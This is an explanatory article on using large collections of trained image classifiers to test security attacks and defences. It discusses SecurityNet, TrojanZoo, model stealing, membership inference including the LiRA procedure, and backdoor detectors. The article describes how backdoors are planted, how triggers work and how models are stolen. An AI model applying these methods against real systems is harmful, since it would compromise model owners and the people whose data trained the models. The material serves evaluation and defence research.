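# Collections of trained neural networks as test beds for security attacks and defences

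## Why attacks and defences are tested on many models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Machine-learning security researchers study how an attacker might copy a trained model, fool it, plant hidden behaviour in it or work out whose data was used to train it. They also design defences, and they need trained models to experiment on for both kinds of work.

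Most papers test attacks and defences on a handful of models that their authors trained for the purpose. Fewer use a model collection, also called a model zoo, which is a set of trained networks, often hundreds or thousands, assembled and labelled so that a method can run on all of them. The argument for this extra work is that trained models differ greatly in ways that affect security.

### What goes into a trained model

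A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections, without the weights it learns in training. The dataset is the set of examples it learns from. The training recipe is everything else the network's maker chooses about training: the optimiser (the rule for changing the weights after each batch), the learning rate (how big the changes are), the number of epochs (passes through the data), augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and the starting weights, which usually come from a random seed.

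Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, trained tens of thousands of small image classifiers so that readers can compare networks that differ in only one respect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used the same recipe to train a thousand copies of a tiny network with under 3,000 weights and a thousand copies of a medium one with 10,853. The tiny networks averaged 48.7% accuracy and the medium ones 61.5%. The dataset matters at least as much as network size. With the same architecture and recipe, the tiny network correctly classified 91.1% of MNIST's handwritten digits and 72.7% of Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing.

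The recipe had the largest effect. Among the thousand medium networks, which differed only in their seed, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. When the same researchers also varied settings such as the optimiser, the initialisation method and the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), the standard deviation rose to 21.8 points, average accuracy fell to 39.6%, and some networks hardly learned the task.

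Training recipes can also differ in ways that accuracy does not show. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) took ten pre-trained transformers, a newer type of network, and trained each one further on a second dataset under 24 different recipes. The learning rate had little effect on accuracy but a strong effect on the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, which some attacks exploit.

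### Four attacks and how researchers score them

**Membership inference** is an attack meant to reveal whether a given example was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its patients' scans. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so an attacker who has one person's scan can submit it and check the model's confidence. High confidence suggests that the person was a patient there. Researchers often score the attack by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member of the training set a higher score than a random outsider. If two members score 0.99 and 0.80, and two outsiders score 0.90 and 0.60, the member scores higher in three of the four member-outsider pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

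In **model stealing**, the attacker copies a target model by sending it inputs, collecting its answers and training a new model, the surrogate, on them. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the attacker sees the probabilities of all classes for every query and may give the surrogate a different architecture from the target's. Two natural measures are the surrogate's accuracy on the original task and its agreement with the target. If the surrogate labels 81 of 100 test images correctly and gives the target's answer on 85 of them, its accuracy is 81% and its agreement is 85%.

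**Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker alters slightly, after training, so that the model misclassifies them. A common limit on CIFAR-10 allows the attacker to change each colour value by up to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90, the attack success rate is 67%. The network's robust accuracy, the share of all images it still classifies correctly under attack, is 30%.

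**Backdoors** are hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly until a small yellow square appears on a stop sign, and then report a speed limit. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, write the attacker's aim as a quantity to minimise over the training data:

ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t) + λ · ℓ(f(x), y)

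Here f is the model, x a clean input, y its correct label, x ⊕ r the same input with the trigger r added, and t the class the attacker wants. The function ℓ measures how wrong an output is. Minimising the left-hand term trains the model to output t whenever the input contains the trigger, while minimising the right-hand term keeps it accurate on all other inputs so that its owner notices nothing. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

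The attack success rate also applies to backdoors. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images with the trigger as class t, the rate is 95%. Defenders use a detector, a program that inspects a model or its inputs and estimates whether a backdoor is present. Its false positive rate is the share of clean models (or inputs) that it wrongly flags, so a detector that flags 2 of 40 clean models has a rate of 5%.

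### The one-off experiment

Zhang and colleagues looked at eleven well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing, and found that the target models in every one had been trained from scratch. Researchers usually choose one or two popular and fairly simple architectures, such as ResNet-18 or VGG-16 (the numbers are layer counts), and train a few copies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs). They then test their attack or defence on these few models.

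Working this way is reasonable because large models are expensive to train, and researchers who train the target themselves know exactly which examples went into it, which they need to know to score membership inference. But security researchers seldom spend weeks tuning a classifier that they only mean to attack, so their models tend to be less accurate. The CIFAR-100 models in those popular papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, while public models (those whose trained weights anyone can download) trained for ordinary purposes averaged 78.5% on the same task.

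A narrow choice of dataset can also decide which method looks best. Pang and colleagues tested eight backdoor attacks on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a faint trigger of three by three pixels, two of the attacks, Latent Backdoor and IMC, looked equally effective, each succeeding 100% of the time. The test on ten classes of ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, used an equally faint trigger of seven by seven pixels. IMC still succeeded 96.6% of the time there, but Latent Backdoor succeeded only 11.4% of the time, roughly what random guessing would give.

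### Counting models instead of images

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough to measure an attack's success rate on a single network to within about one percentage point. But a claim about an attack normally covers a whole class of models ("this works on image classifiers"), and an experiment on one network tests only one case of it.

A little algebra shows how weakly the extra images help. Let the true success rate vary from model to model with standard deviation s around an average p, and test k models on m images each. The variance of the measured average is then roughly

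s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)

Suppose s is 10 percentage points and p is 50%. Testing one model on 10,000 images gives a standard error of 10 points, nearly all of it from s²/k, which adding images does not reduce. Testing ten models on 1,000 images each uses the same total number of images but gives a standard error of 3.2 points.

The problem is worse for backdoor detectors, because a detector that classifies whole models gives only one result per model. Suppose it raises no false alarms on n independent clean models. If its actual false positive rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

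| Clean models tested, with no false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A detector that raises no false alarms on twenty clean models could still have a false positive rate of up to 14%. If a company screened 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which contained backdoors, a detector with that rate would flag about 139 of the 990 clean ones. Even if it caught all ten backdoored models, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The same formula applies to misses. Pang and colleagues made ten backdoored models for each attack in each setting, which is more than most one-off experiments offer, but a detector that caught all ten could still miss up to 26% of such models.

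The formula assumes independent models, but a collection's headline count often includes related ones. *WeightCLIP* (2026) describes a collection of 10,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights. The collection covers 100 models on each of 20 datasets, with five checkpoints from neighbouring epochs of each training run, so there are 2,000 runs and n is at most 2,000. In Falk and colleagues' collection of transformers, all 240 further-trained models descend from ten pre-trained ones. The distance in weights between a further-trained model and its ancestor is about a tenth of the distance between two ancestors. A study of the effect of pre-training would therefore have only ten cases in that collection.

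### Four ways to assemble a collection

One option is to gather public models from the internet. SecurityNet uses 910 of them. Nobody trained these models with the tester's attack in mind, so they are useful for checking whether a laboratory result holds on networks that people actually use. They are poor for explaining why it does or doesn't, because their properties come in whatever combinations their makers chose. This creates confounders, which are properties that vary together with the one under study and may be the real cause of a difference. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) faced this problem in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* when they needed vision transformers of many sizes. Pre-trained versions exist for only a few sizes, and each size has its own pre-training recipe, so a difference between large and small models could come from the size or the recipe. They instead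 derived all their sizes from models of one size.

Contestants can also submit the models, as they do for RobustBench, a leaderboard for resistance to adversarial examples. Such a collection is good evidence of the best that motivated experts can currently do on one common test, but it is a poor sample of anything else, because entrants build on each other's work and submit models they expect to score well. Fifty entries may therefore amount to far fewer than fifty independent cases.

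The natural way to study causes is to train a model at every point of a planned grid of architectures, datasets and recipes. If two groups of models differ only in their optimiser, the optimiser is the obvious explanation for any difference in how well an attack works on them. However, a method can learn patterns that come from how the grid was built. Schürholt and colleagues trained the same grid twice, once with random seeds and once with seeds 1 to 10 repeated at every point. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict, from a model's raw weights, which of four initialisation methods had produced its starting weights. On the MNIST models, the classifier was right 94.3% of the time with repeated seeds and 42.6% with random seeds. Repeated seeds produce repeated starting weights, so the classifier could recognise patterns in the test models that it had already seen in the training models.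 A study that used only the repeated-seed models would have reported a high accuracy that did not hold for models trained with other seeds.

Finally, an organiser can build models to order and keep the answers secret, as in TrojAI, a US government programme with 19,264 models built to test backdoor detectors. Secrecy stops entrants from tuning a detector to the answers, so the error rates are credible, at least for models of the kind the organiser built. Pang and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Entrants don't know which attack was used on which model, so they struggle to say what a detector is good at. The organiser also fixes the attacks in advance, so nobody can test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

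### From toolkits to model zoos

Early attempts to standardise testing in this field produced toolkits, which supply code for many attacks and defences but leave users to build most of the models. Ling and colleagues presented one called DEEPSEC at a leading security conference in 2019. They rewrote a range of published attacks and defences to fit a single interface and compared them all.

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found several flaws in DEEPSEC's evaluation. DEEPSEC's implementation of FGSM, a simple one-step attack, succeeded 30.4% of the time on an MNIST model, while Carlini's reached 66% on the same model. Ling and colleagues had made their adversarial examples against undefended models and reused them on the defended ones, without adapting them to the defences. They ranked defences by average performance across attacks, although a real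 attacker would use whichever attack works. They also trained one of the strongest known defences on too small a network and for 20 epochs instead of the 83 it needs, so a weaker related defence appeared more secure because of the training error.

DEEPSEC also did not report any measure of spread. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much noise, two runs of identical code would differ by more than nine points about a third of the time, which is enough to reorder many of the comparisons. A broader evaluation does not correct errors like these, and each error affects every row of results that depends on it.

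TrojanZoo, from Pang and colleagues, did the same for backdoors, with eight attacks, 14 defences, three families of architecture and five datasets. Some of its results required a wide comparison. When backdoored models were transferred from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, BadNets, the simplest attack in the set, still had a 77% success rate. Latent Backdoor's success rate fell to 10%, although it had been much stronger than BadNets when both were tested on CIFAR-10 alone.

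The large planned collections came from weight space learning, a separate field that uses the weights of trained networks as data for training other models. The field needs thousands of networks. Schürholt and colleagues built a dataset of 50,360, in 27 zoos over eight image datasets, with the weights saved at every epoch. They wanted to predict properties such as a model's accuracy from its weights. They listed adversarial vulnerability among the dataset's possible uses, but ran no attacks.

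Its successors have mostly kept the same interests. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, trained about 2,500 models with between 11,000 and 900 million weights, including 264 small language models. They chose the training recipes so that every zoo would range from badly underfitted to overfitted networks. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) instead learned from arbitrary models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest public repository, which often worked better than learning from laboratory zoos. These downloads are less useful to a security tester, who needs to know what is in each model, because they are largely undocumented. In March 2026 *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) still described security as "largely unexplored" in the field, and two months later *Position* (2026) called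 for zoos that record each model's architecture, training recipe and provenance.

The November 2026 collections of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues include a security test. They argue that the ResNet-18 networks in the 2022 dataset differ only in their seeds, so predicting a property from the weights amounts to predicting seed noise. Their replacement has 1,600 ResNet-18s with varied learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They also trained 200 ResNet-18s with backdoors for each of three attacks: BadNets, which stamps a patch on the image, Blended, which lays a faint pattern over it, and WaNet, which warps it slightly. Their best detector, a network that reads other networks' weights, reached an AUC of at least 0.999 on all three. An older design scored 0.977 on BadNets, 0.553 on WaNet and 0.454 on Blended, so testing it on BadNets alone would have missed that it does about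 as well as chance on the other two. All 600 backdoored models are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, so the near-perfect scores may not hold for other architectures or datasets.

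## SecurityNet: attacks repeated on 910 public models

The 910 public models in SecurityNet are all image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues collected them to check whether well-known attacks and defences work as well on public models as on models that security researchers train themselves. They tested two attacks, model stealing and membership inference, and three backdoor detectors, and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. Several earlier findings did not hold for the public models, though in some cases this is probably because of how the team trained its own attack models.

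### Choosing and labelling the models

The team first listed image-classification datasets from Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and data, and Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions. They then looked for models trained on each dataset, beginning with ready-made libraries such as the official one for PyTorch, the programming framework all 910 models use. They also searched four years of papers from ten leading conferences. For the security conferences they checked every paper by hand, and for the machine-learning and computer-vision ones they searched the code-hosting site GitHub.

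SecurityNet leaves out models with corrupted weights or extremely low accuracy, and duplicates of models that appeared on several sites. It also leaves out the deliberately backdoored models that some researchers publish, so that detectors could be tested on clean models. The paper reports finding no public target models from papers on model stealing or membership inference.

The final collection has 665 benchmark models and 245 security models. The benchmark models come from model libraries, competitions and research unrelated to security. The security models come from papers on trustworthy machine learning and mostly concern adversarial examples. Together, the models cover 42 datasets and 220 architectures from 60 families, introduced between 2012 and 2022.

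Five researchers labelled every model with details such as its dataset, number of classes, year and place of publication, and its authors' country. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). But the labels don't include the training recipe, so someone who finds that one architecture in SecurityNet is easier to attack than another can't check whether the recipe is the reason.

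### Are security researchers' models undertrained?

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the security models were less accurate than benchmark models with similar architectures. The CIFAR-100 targets in well-known attack papers were 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the benchmark models. Zhang and colleagues also point to two papers from 2022 whose CIFAR-10 targets reached only 79% and 77% accuracy. One of these papers also used a CIFAR-100 target with 20% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of tuning, since security researchers often try only one batch size, learning rate and optimiser.

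Two other causes probably contribute. Membership inference researchers commonly split a dataset into four equal parts and train the target on only one, because they need the others for testing and practice models. A network trained on a quarter of the data will usually be less accurate, even with good tuning. Many of the security models come from research on adversarial examples, and training a network to resist such examples usually lowers its accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. A low score can therefore reflect poor tuning, little data or training against adversarial examples, and these may affect an attack in different ways.

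### Stealing 389 models

The stealing experiment used 389 benchmark models trained on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, the full ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CUB-200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species). The attacker had half of the target's training images, sent them to the target and recorded the probabilities it returned. The attacker then trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on these probabilities for 30 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01. More accurate surrogates also agreed more with their targets (correlation 0.991), so the team mainly reported accuracy.

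| Dataset | Surrogate accuracy as a share of target accuracy | Correlation between target and surrogate accuracy | Change when queries come from ImageNet | Change with a larger surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.3% | −0.603 | −27.8% | −5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | −0.693 | −19.0% | −29.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | not given | −0.873 | −41.7% | −47.3% |
| ImageNet | 49.6% | −0.844 | not tested | not tested |
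| CUB-200-2011 | not given | not given | −21.4% | not tested |

The attack worked well on SVHN but much less well on ImageNet, where targets averaged 73.1% accuracy and surrogates 36.3%. It did even worse on CUB, although the CUB targets were about as accurate as the ImageNet ones. Zhang and colleagues describe CUB as an outlier, but a shortage of data may explain the result. The attacker gets half of CUB's 5,994 training images, or about 15 per species, compared with about 640 per class on ImageNet. An earlier attack, Knockoff Nets, did better on CUB, and the team notes that its target and surrogate were both pre-trained on ImageNet.

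Within each dataset for which SecurityNet reports a correlation, more accurate targets were harder to steal. For most ImageNet targets with accuracy above 75%, the surrogate scored 40% or less. The surrogate of RegNetY-320, a network with about 145 million weights, scored only 25.6%. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where nearly all surrogates scored between 74% and 79%. The correlation of −0.693 there corresponds to a decline of a few points.

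One possible reason for the pattern is that the attacker's queries were images the target had trained on. A powerful network fits its training images almost perfectly, so it tends to give nearly 100% confidence to one class, and the surrogate learns little more than the correct label. A weaker network spreads its probabilities more widely, so the surrogate also learns which classes the target treats as similar. The results that Zhang and colleagues posted online for 56 of the CIFAR-100 targets fit this explanation. Surrogates averaged 50.6% for the six targets with training accuracy below 90%, and 42.0% for the 24 with training accuracy above 99.9%. Repeating the attack with images that none of the targets had seen in training would help to test this explanation.

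Among the security models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between target accuracy and surrogate accuracy was again negative (−0.362) for the more accurate targets, but it was +0.998 for the less accurate ones. This is probably because the attack can't produce a CIFAR-10 surrogate much above 79% accuracy, whatever the target. A faithful copy of a 70% accurate target also scores about 70%, so improving the target improves the copy, but only up to that limit. A researcher who tested only poorly performing targets would therefore conclude that accurate models are easier to steal, which is the opposite of what happened with the benchmark models.

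### Why the larger surrogate did worse

Experiments with Knockoff Nets had suggested that a larger surrogate can steal a model better. In SecurityNet, replacing the ResNet-18 surrogate with WRN-50, a much wider network with 50 layers, lowered accuracy on all three datasets tested. The paper concludes that larger surrogates do not improve stealing on public models.

The posted results suggest another explanation. On the 44 CIFAR-10 targets that Zhang and colleagues report individually, ResNet-18 surrogates averaged 76.3% and WRN-50 surrogates 57.6%. On the 56 CIFAR-100 targets, the averages were 45.3% and 23.0%. The falls in the last column of the table above must therefore be proportions, since a drop of 47.3 percentage points would take the CIFAR-100 scores below zero. WRN-50 did worse than ResNet-18 against all 100 of these targets, including the smallest, so the complexity of the targets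 can't be the main problem. Against one 20-layer target, WRN-50 scored 59.5% and ResNet-18 scored 79.4%.

WRN-50's accuracy of 57.6% on CIFAR-10 is very low for a network of its size. Other wide ResNets among the targets score about 97%, and one target with only 176,122 weights scores 93.4%. Those networks trained on twice as many images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 points. WRN-50 was probably undertrained. The only recipe the team describes for surrogates amounts to 30 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. A standard recipe for wide ResNets runs for about 200 epochs on all 50,000, which is about 13 times as much training.

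The failure of larger surrogates is therefore weak evidence about model stealing. A fairer comparison would tune the training recipe for each surrogate and, as a control, train the same network on the same images with their true labels. If WRN-50 scored 58% there too, the low score would be due to the recipe rather than to stealing. The ResNet-18 surrogates also look undertrained, so a more careful attacker might do much better than, for example, the 25.6% for RegNetY-320.

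In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They point out that an attacker can also gain an advantage by starting the surrogate from pre-trained weights instead of from scratch, and that researchers often don't report which they did. That makes it hard to tell whether two studies disagree because of their targets or their surrogates.

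### Membership inference on public models

Membership inference is harder to study on public models because the attacker can't control their training. Zhang and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker than most studies do, one who already knows some of the training images and wants to identify others. They used the dataset's official test images as the examples outside the training set. (Other collections avoid this problem by training models on randomly chosen examples.) They tried three attacks.

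The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. The team found that its success followed the model's overfitting, meaning training accuracy minus test accuracy, and took this as a sign that the attack would transfer well to unfamiliar models. But the relationship is a matter of arithmetic. Let a be the training accuracy and b the test accuracy. A random member outscores a random outsider when the model gets the member right and the outsider wrong, which has probability a(1 − b). Ties count as half, so

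AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

One CIFAR-100 target has a gap of 16.9 percentage points between training and test accuracy. The formula predicts an AUC of 0.584, and the measured value was 0.585.

Another attack uses a score called modified entropy, from earlier work by Song and Mittal. If the model gives probability pᵢ to class i, and y is the correct class, the score is

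−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ), with the sum taken over all classes except y

A low score suggests that the example was a member of the training set. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three classes. The score is 0.016 if the first class is correct and 4.92 if the second is. Ordinary entropy is 0.39 in both cases because it does not depend on which class is correct.

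The last attack trains a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, to recognise members from the full list of probabilities.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, modified entropy had an average AUC of only about 0.565, although earlier papers had reported results far better than guessing on the same datasets. The team thinks those papers attacked models that overfitted more. The AUC was above 0.8 for nearly all models on CUB but generally below 0.6 on ImageNet, even though the ImageNet models overfitted more than the CIFAR-10 ones.

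The number of training images per class may explain part of this, since the attack tended to work better on datasets with fewer. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, ImageNet has about 1,280, CIFAR-100 has 500 and CUB has 30. The CUB result needs checking, though. One graph in the paper puts the overfitting of the CUB models between −0.72 and −0.64, which would mean that they did far worse on their training images than on new ones, but the paper's discussion of these models assumes that they overfitted heavily.

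Overfitting also leaves much of the difference between individual models unexplained. The posted table includes two wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, one with 20 layers and one with 40. Both have 81.9% test accuracy and an overfitting gap of 18.1 points, but the AUC of modified entropy is 0.82 on the 20-layer network and 0.66 on the 40-layer one. Testing only one of these networks could have given a misleading impression of how vulnerable such models are.

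The MLP attack did no better than guessing on most CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, which may be another problem with training the attacker. For 36 of the 44 CIFAR-10 models with individual results, its AUC was within 0.0002 of 0.5, as would happen if the attack network gave almost every image the same score. The modified entropy attack did better than guessing on all 44, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.60.

On ImageNet, the MLP attack improved when it received only the three highest probabilities instead of all 1,000. Its AUC rose by 5.1% on average and came close to that of modified entropy. An earlier study on simpler datasets had found no difference between the two inputs. The first layer of the attack network has 64,000 connections to learn with 1,000 inputs and 192 with three, so the smaller version has less capacity to learn noise. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 and CUB, which have fewer classes.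 Someone developing the attack on CIFAR-10, which has only ten probabilities, would have had little reason to try the change.

The less accurate security models also seemed safer from membership inference than benchmark models with a similar amount of overfitting. Researchers who test an attack on such models may underestimate the risk to the more accurate models that companies deploy.

SecurityNet covers adversarial examples only in a short appendix because leaderboards such as RobustBench already cover them. More accurate models again appeared harder to attack with FGSM, the one-step attack that Carlini tested. Changes of up to 0.1 per colour value lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet by 49.1 percentage points and that of a 1,202-layer ResNet by 16.1. But FGSM is a weak attack, and a network that resists it may still fail against a stronger one.

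### Three backdoor detectors on clean models

The team tested one detector that inspects a model and two that inspect its inputs.

**Neural Cleanse** looks for a small change that makes a model assign any image to one particular class. For each class t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, by minimising

ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ|m|

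over a set of clean images x. The left-hand term pushes the model to answer t, and the right-hand term keeps the mask small. A backdoored model should need an unusually small mask for the attacker's chosen class, because its trigger already does the job. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes for all classes. It takes their median, measures how far each size lies from it, and divides by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. If a class lies more than 2 units below the median, the detector flags the model.

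Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 20, 55, 58, 60, 62, 63, 65, 66, 68 and 70. The median is 62.5 and the median distance from it is 4, so one unit is 5.93. The smallest mask lies 7.2 units below the median, and the detector raises an alarm. If the smallest mask were 48 instead, it would still lie 2.4 units below the median and raise an alarm, although 48 is not much smaller than 55. The detector flags masks that are small compared with the others, even if they are too large to be plausible triggers.

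STRIP checks one incoming image at a time. It blends the image with ten others and records the model's prediction for each blend. The predictions should vary if the image is clean, because each blend mixes different objects, but the model should keep predicting the attacker's class if the image contains a trigger. STRIP therefore flags the image if the predictions have low entropy, meaning that they vary little.

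**NEO** looks for the trigger itself. It paints over a small random region of an image with the image's dominant colour. If the prediction changes, the region might contain a trigger, so NEO pastes it onto other test images. If more than 80% of them change class, NEO labels the original image as backdoored. The team used regions of four by four pixels and tried 200 for each image.

Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the benchmark models trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN as backdoored, far more than its inventors had reported for their own models. One supposed trigger for an SVHN model was a mask that traced the digit 8, and one for a CIFAR-10 model traced the outline of a bird, the class in question. The models had changed their predictions because the masks replaced most of the object.

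The detector's threshold may be enough to explain these rates. If the ten mask sizes of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than 2 units below the median. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. The close match with 20.9% could be partly luck, since real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution and ten values give only a rough estimate of their spread. The same calculation gives about 90% for a dataset with 100 classes, so a threshold that seems strict for one class can be far too loose for a whole model.

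Neural Cleanse was also slow. It took 802 seconds to check a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while STRIP took 32 and NEO 18. The team estimates that a model with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take at least 100 times as long, or about 22 hours.

STRIP and NEO raised no false alarms on any model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the detectors are robust, but it doesn't show whether they catch backdoors, since a program that always answers "clean" would also have a false positive rate of zero. STRIP and NEO can only detect a backdoor when an image contains the trigger, and the team gave them 2,000 ordinary test images. Both would probably have raised no alarms even if some of the models had contained backdoors. The team adds that the measurements fell far short of the alarm thresholds, which might mean that the detectors are reliable or that the thresholds are too lenient. Finding out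 which would require tests on backdoored models with triggered images.

The team also assumed that the benchmark models were clean. This is reasonable for models from well-known libraries, but nobody had verified it. Inspecting the masks by eye can rule out a small patch, but it is less useful against triggers without a patch, such as WaNet's slight warping. If a few of the models had backdoors, some alarms the team counted as false were correct.

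### How the mix of datasets changes the result

The two false positive rates for Neural Cleanse show how much a single overall figure can depend on what a collection contains. Suppose that one collection has 80% CIFAR-10 models and 20% SVHN models. Its pooled rate would be

0.8 × 20.9% + 0.2 × 13.7% = 19.5%

A collection with the proportions reversed would give 15.1%, even though the detector behaves the same on each dataset. Now suppose a rival detector is worse on both datasets, with false positive rates of 22% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on SVHN. If it were tested on the second collection, its overall rate would be 16.4%, and it would look better than Neural Cleanse did on the first.

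Pooling models across datasets could reverse the main finding on model stealing. Within each dataset, target accuracy and surrogate accuracy are negatively correlated. But SVHN models are both more accurate and easier to steal than ImageNet models, so a single correlation across all 389 targets would be positive. It would suggest that more accurate models are easier to steal, when the difference comes from the datasets.

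Reporting each dataset separately removes this problem, but models within a dataset may still have a lot in common. The 44 CIFAR-10 targets with individual results come from only 11 architecture families. Some models may also share a source. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the imgclsmob library offers pre-trained models for the same five datasets as the stealing experiment. If many of the 389 targets came from that library, they may have been trained in similar ways, and would then count as far fewer than 389 independent cases.

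### Updates and later use

Zhang and colleagues planned to add new models twice a year to track whether networks were becoming more or less vulnerable. There is no sign that they have added any. The total on their project website was still 910 in January 2026, and the newest architecture in the collection dates from 2022. In June 2025 the online repository named in their paper held a table of results for 100 models, some empty folders and a notice reading "Code and database coming soon". By April 2026 they had a newer repository, where they marked the dataset as released but also promised to publish the models "in phases". Papers with Code closed in July 2025, so nobody can now repeat the search from the same starting point, although Kaggle and GitHub are still running.

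Few researchers seem to have used SecurityNet. No attack or defence paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested its method on the collection, and two of SecurityNet's authors went back to training their own target models for *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025). That paper tests a system in which language models carry out membership inference, model stealing and two other attacks without human help. It uses 20 target models, one for each combination of four architectures and five datasets. On one of the CIFAR-10 targets, the system identified members with 85.5% accuracy. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but that target was evidently much more exposed than the 44 public CIFAR-10 models, on which modified entropy never exceeded an AUC of about 0.60.

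Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference studies usually need target models trained for the purpose, and suggest only that researchers add a few public models as case studies. Few researchers seem to do this. Of the 47 papers on model stealing that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 used CIFAR-10 and only eight used CIFAR-100. Twenty attacked a ResNet-34, and six did not fully describe the target's architecture.

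A more recent example, *Gecko* (2026), describes a system that makes part of a classifier public to speed up private use of the rest. The paper tests whether the public part makes the model easier to steal. The two target models started from a pre-trained network and reached 94.5% and 95.5% accuracy, so the complaint about undertrained models doesn't apply. But both use ResNet-50 and Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, so the result may not hold for other architectures or tasks.

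## Membership inference: collections whose training data are known

A fair test of membership inference compares members with non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. With public models, the experimenter has to assume that this is their only difference. SecurityNet used each dataset's official test images, which the dataset's creators had chosen, as non-members. If the test images were slightly blurrier than the training images, a classifier would be less confident about them even if it had memorised nothing, and the attack would appear to work.

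Public CIFAR-10 models generally share the same official training set, so a given photograph was used to train either all of them or none. Averaging over more of these models, whether 44 or 400, therefore can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of anything unusual about the photograph itself.

### Training on random halves

The alternative is to train many models on one dataset, each on a random half of the data. Any given example is then "in" for about half of the models and "out" for the rest. As in a randomised drug trial, the only systematic difference between the two groups is that one trained on the example.

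In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained 256 models on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and WikiText-103 (a set of Wikipedia articles), and 64 on ImageNet. Each model was trained on half of the dataset, and they chose the halves so that every example was used to train exactly half of the models. For CIFAR-10, each model learned from 25,000 images, and each image was in the training data of 128 models. One CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 one at a time would take about 26 hours. The same 256 models can be used for attacks on all 50,000 images.

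In a separate set of 1,024 CIFAR-10 models, some images get confident, correct predictions from nearly every model, whether or not it trained on them, while others get such predictions only from models that trained on them. An attacker can't tell these two kinds of image apart with a single model, so it helps to have many.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues used these populations to build the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains reference models to learn how a network's output on an example depends on whether the network was trained on that example. For an example with correct class y, the attack runs as follows.

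1. Record each reference model's confidence p in class y, and convert it to the score φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but these scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
2. Fit one normal curve to the scores from the in models and another to the scores from the out models. This gives two means, μ_in and μ_out, and two standard deviations, σ_in and σ_out.
3. Query the target model and compute its score, φ_obs.
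4. Divide the height of the in curve at that score by the height of the out curve:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²)

5. Call the example a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a photograph shows a bird in an odd pose. Its out scores average 2 and its in scores average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target is 98.9% confident in "bird", which is a score of 4.5. The ratio is

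Λ = exp(−(4.5 − 5)²/2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

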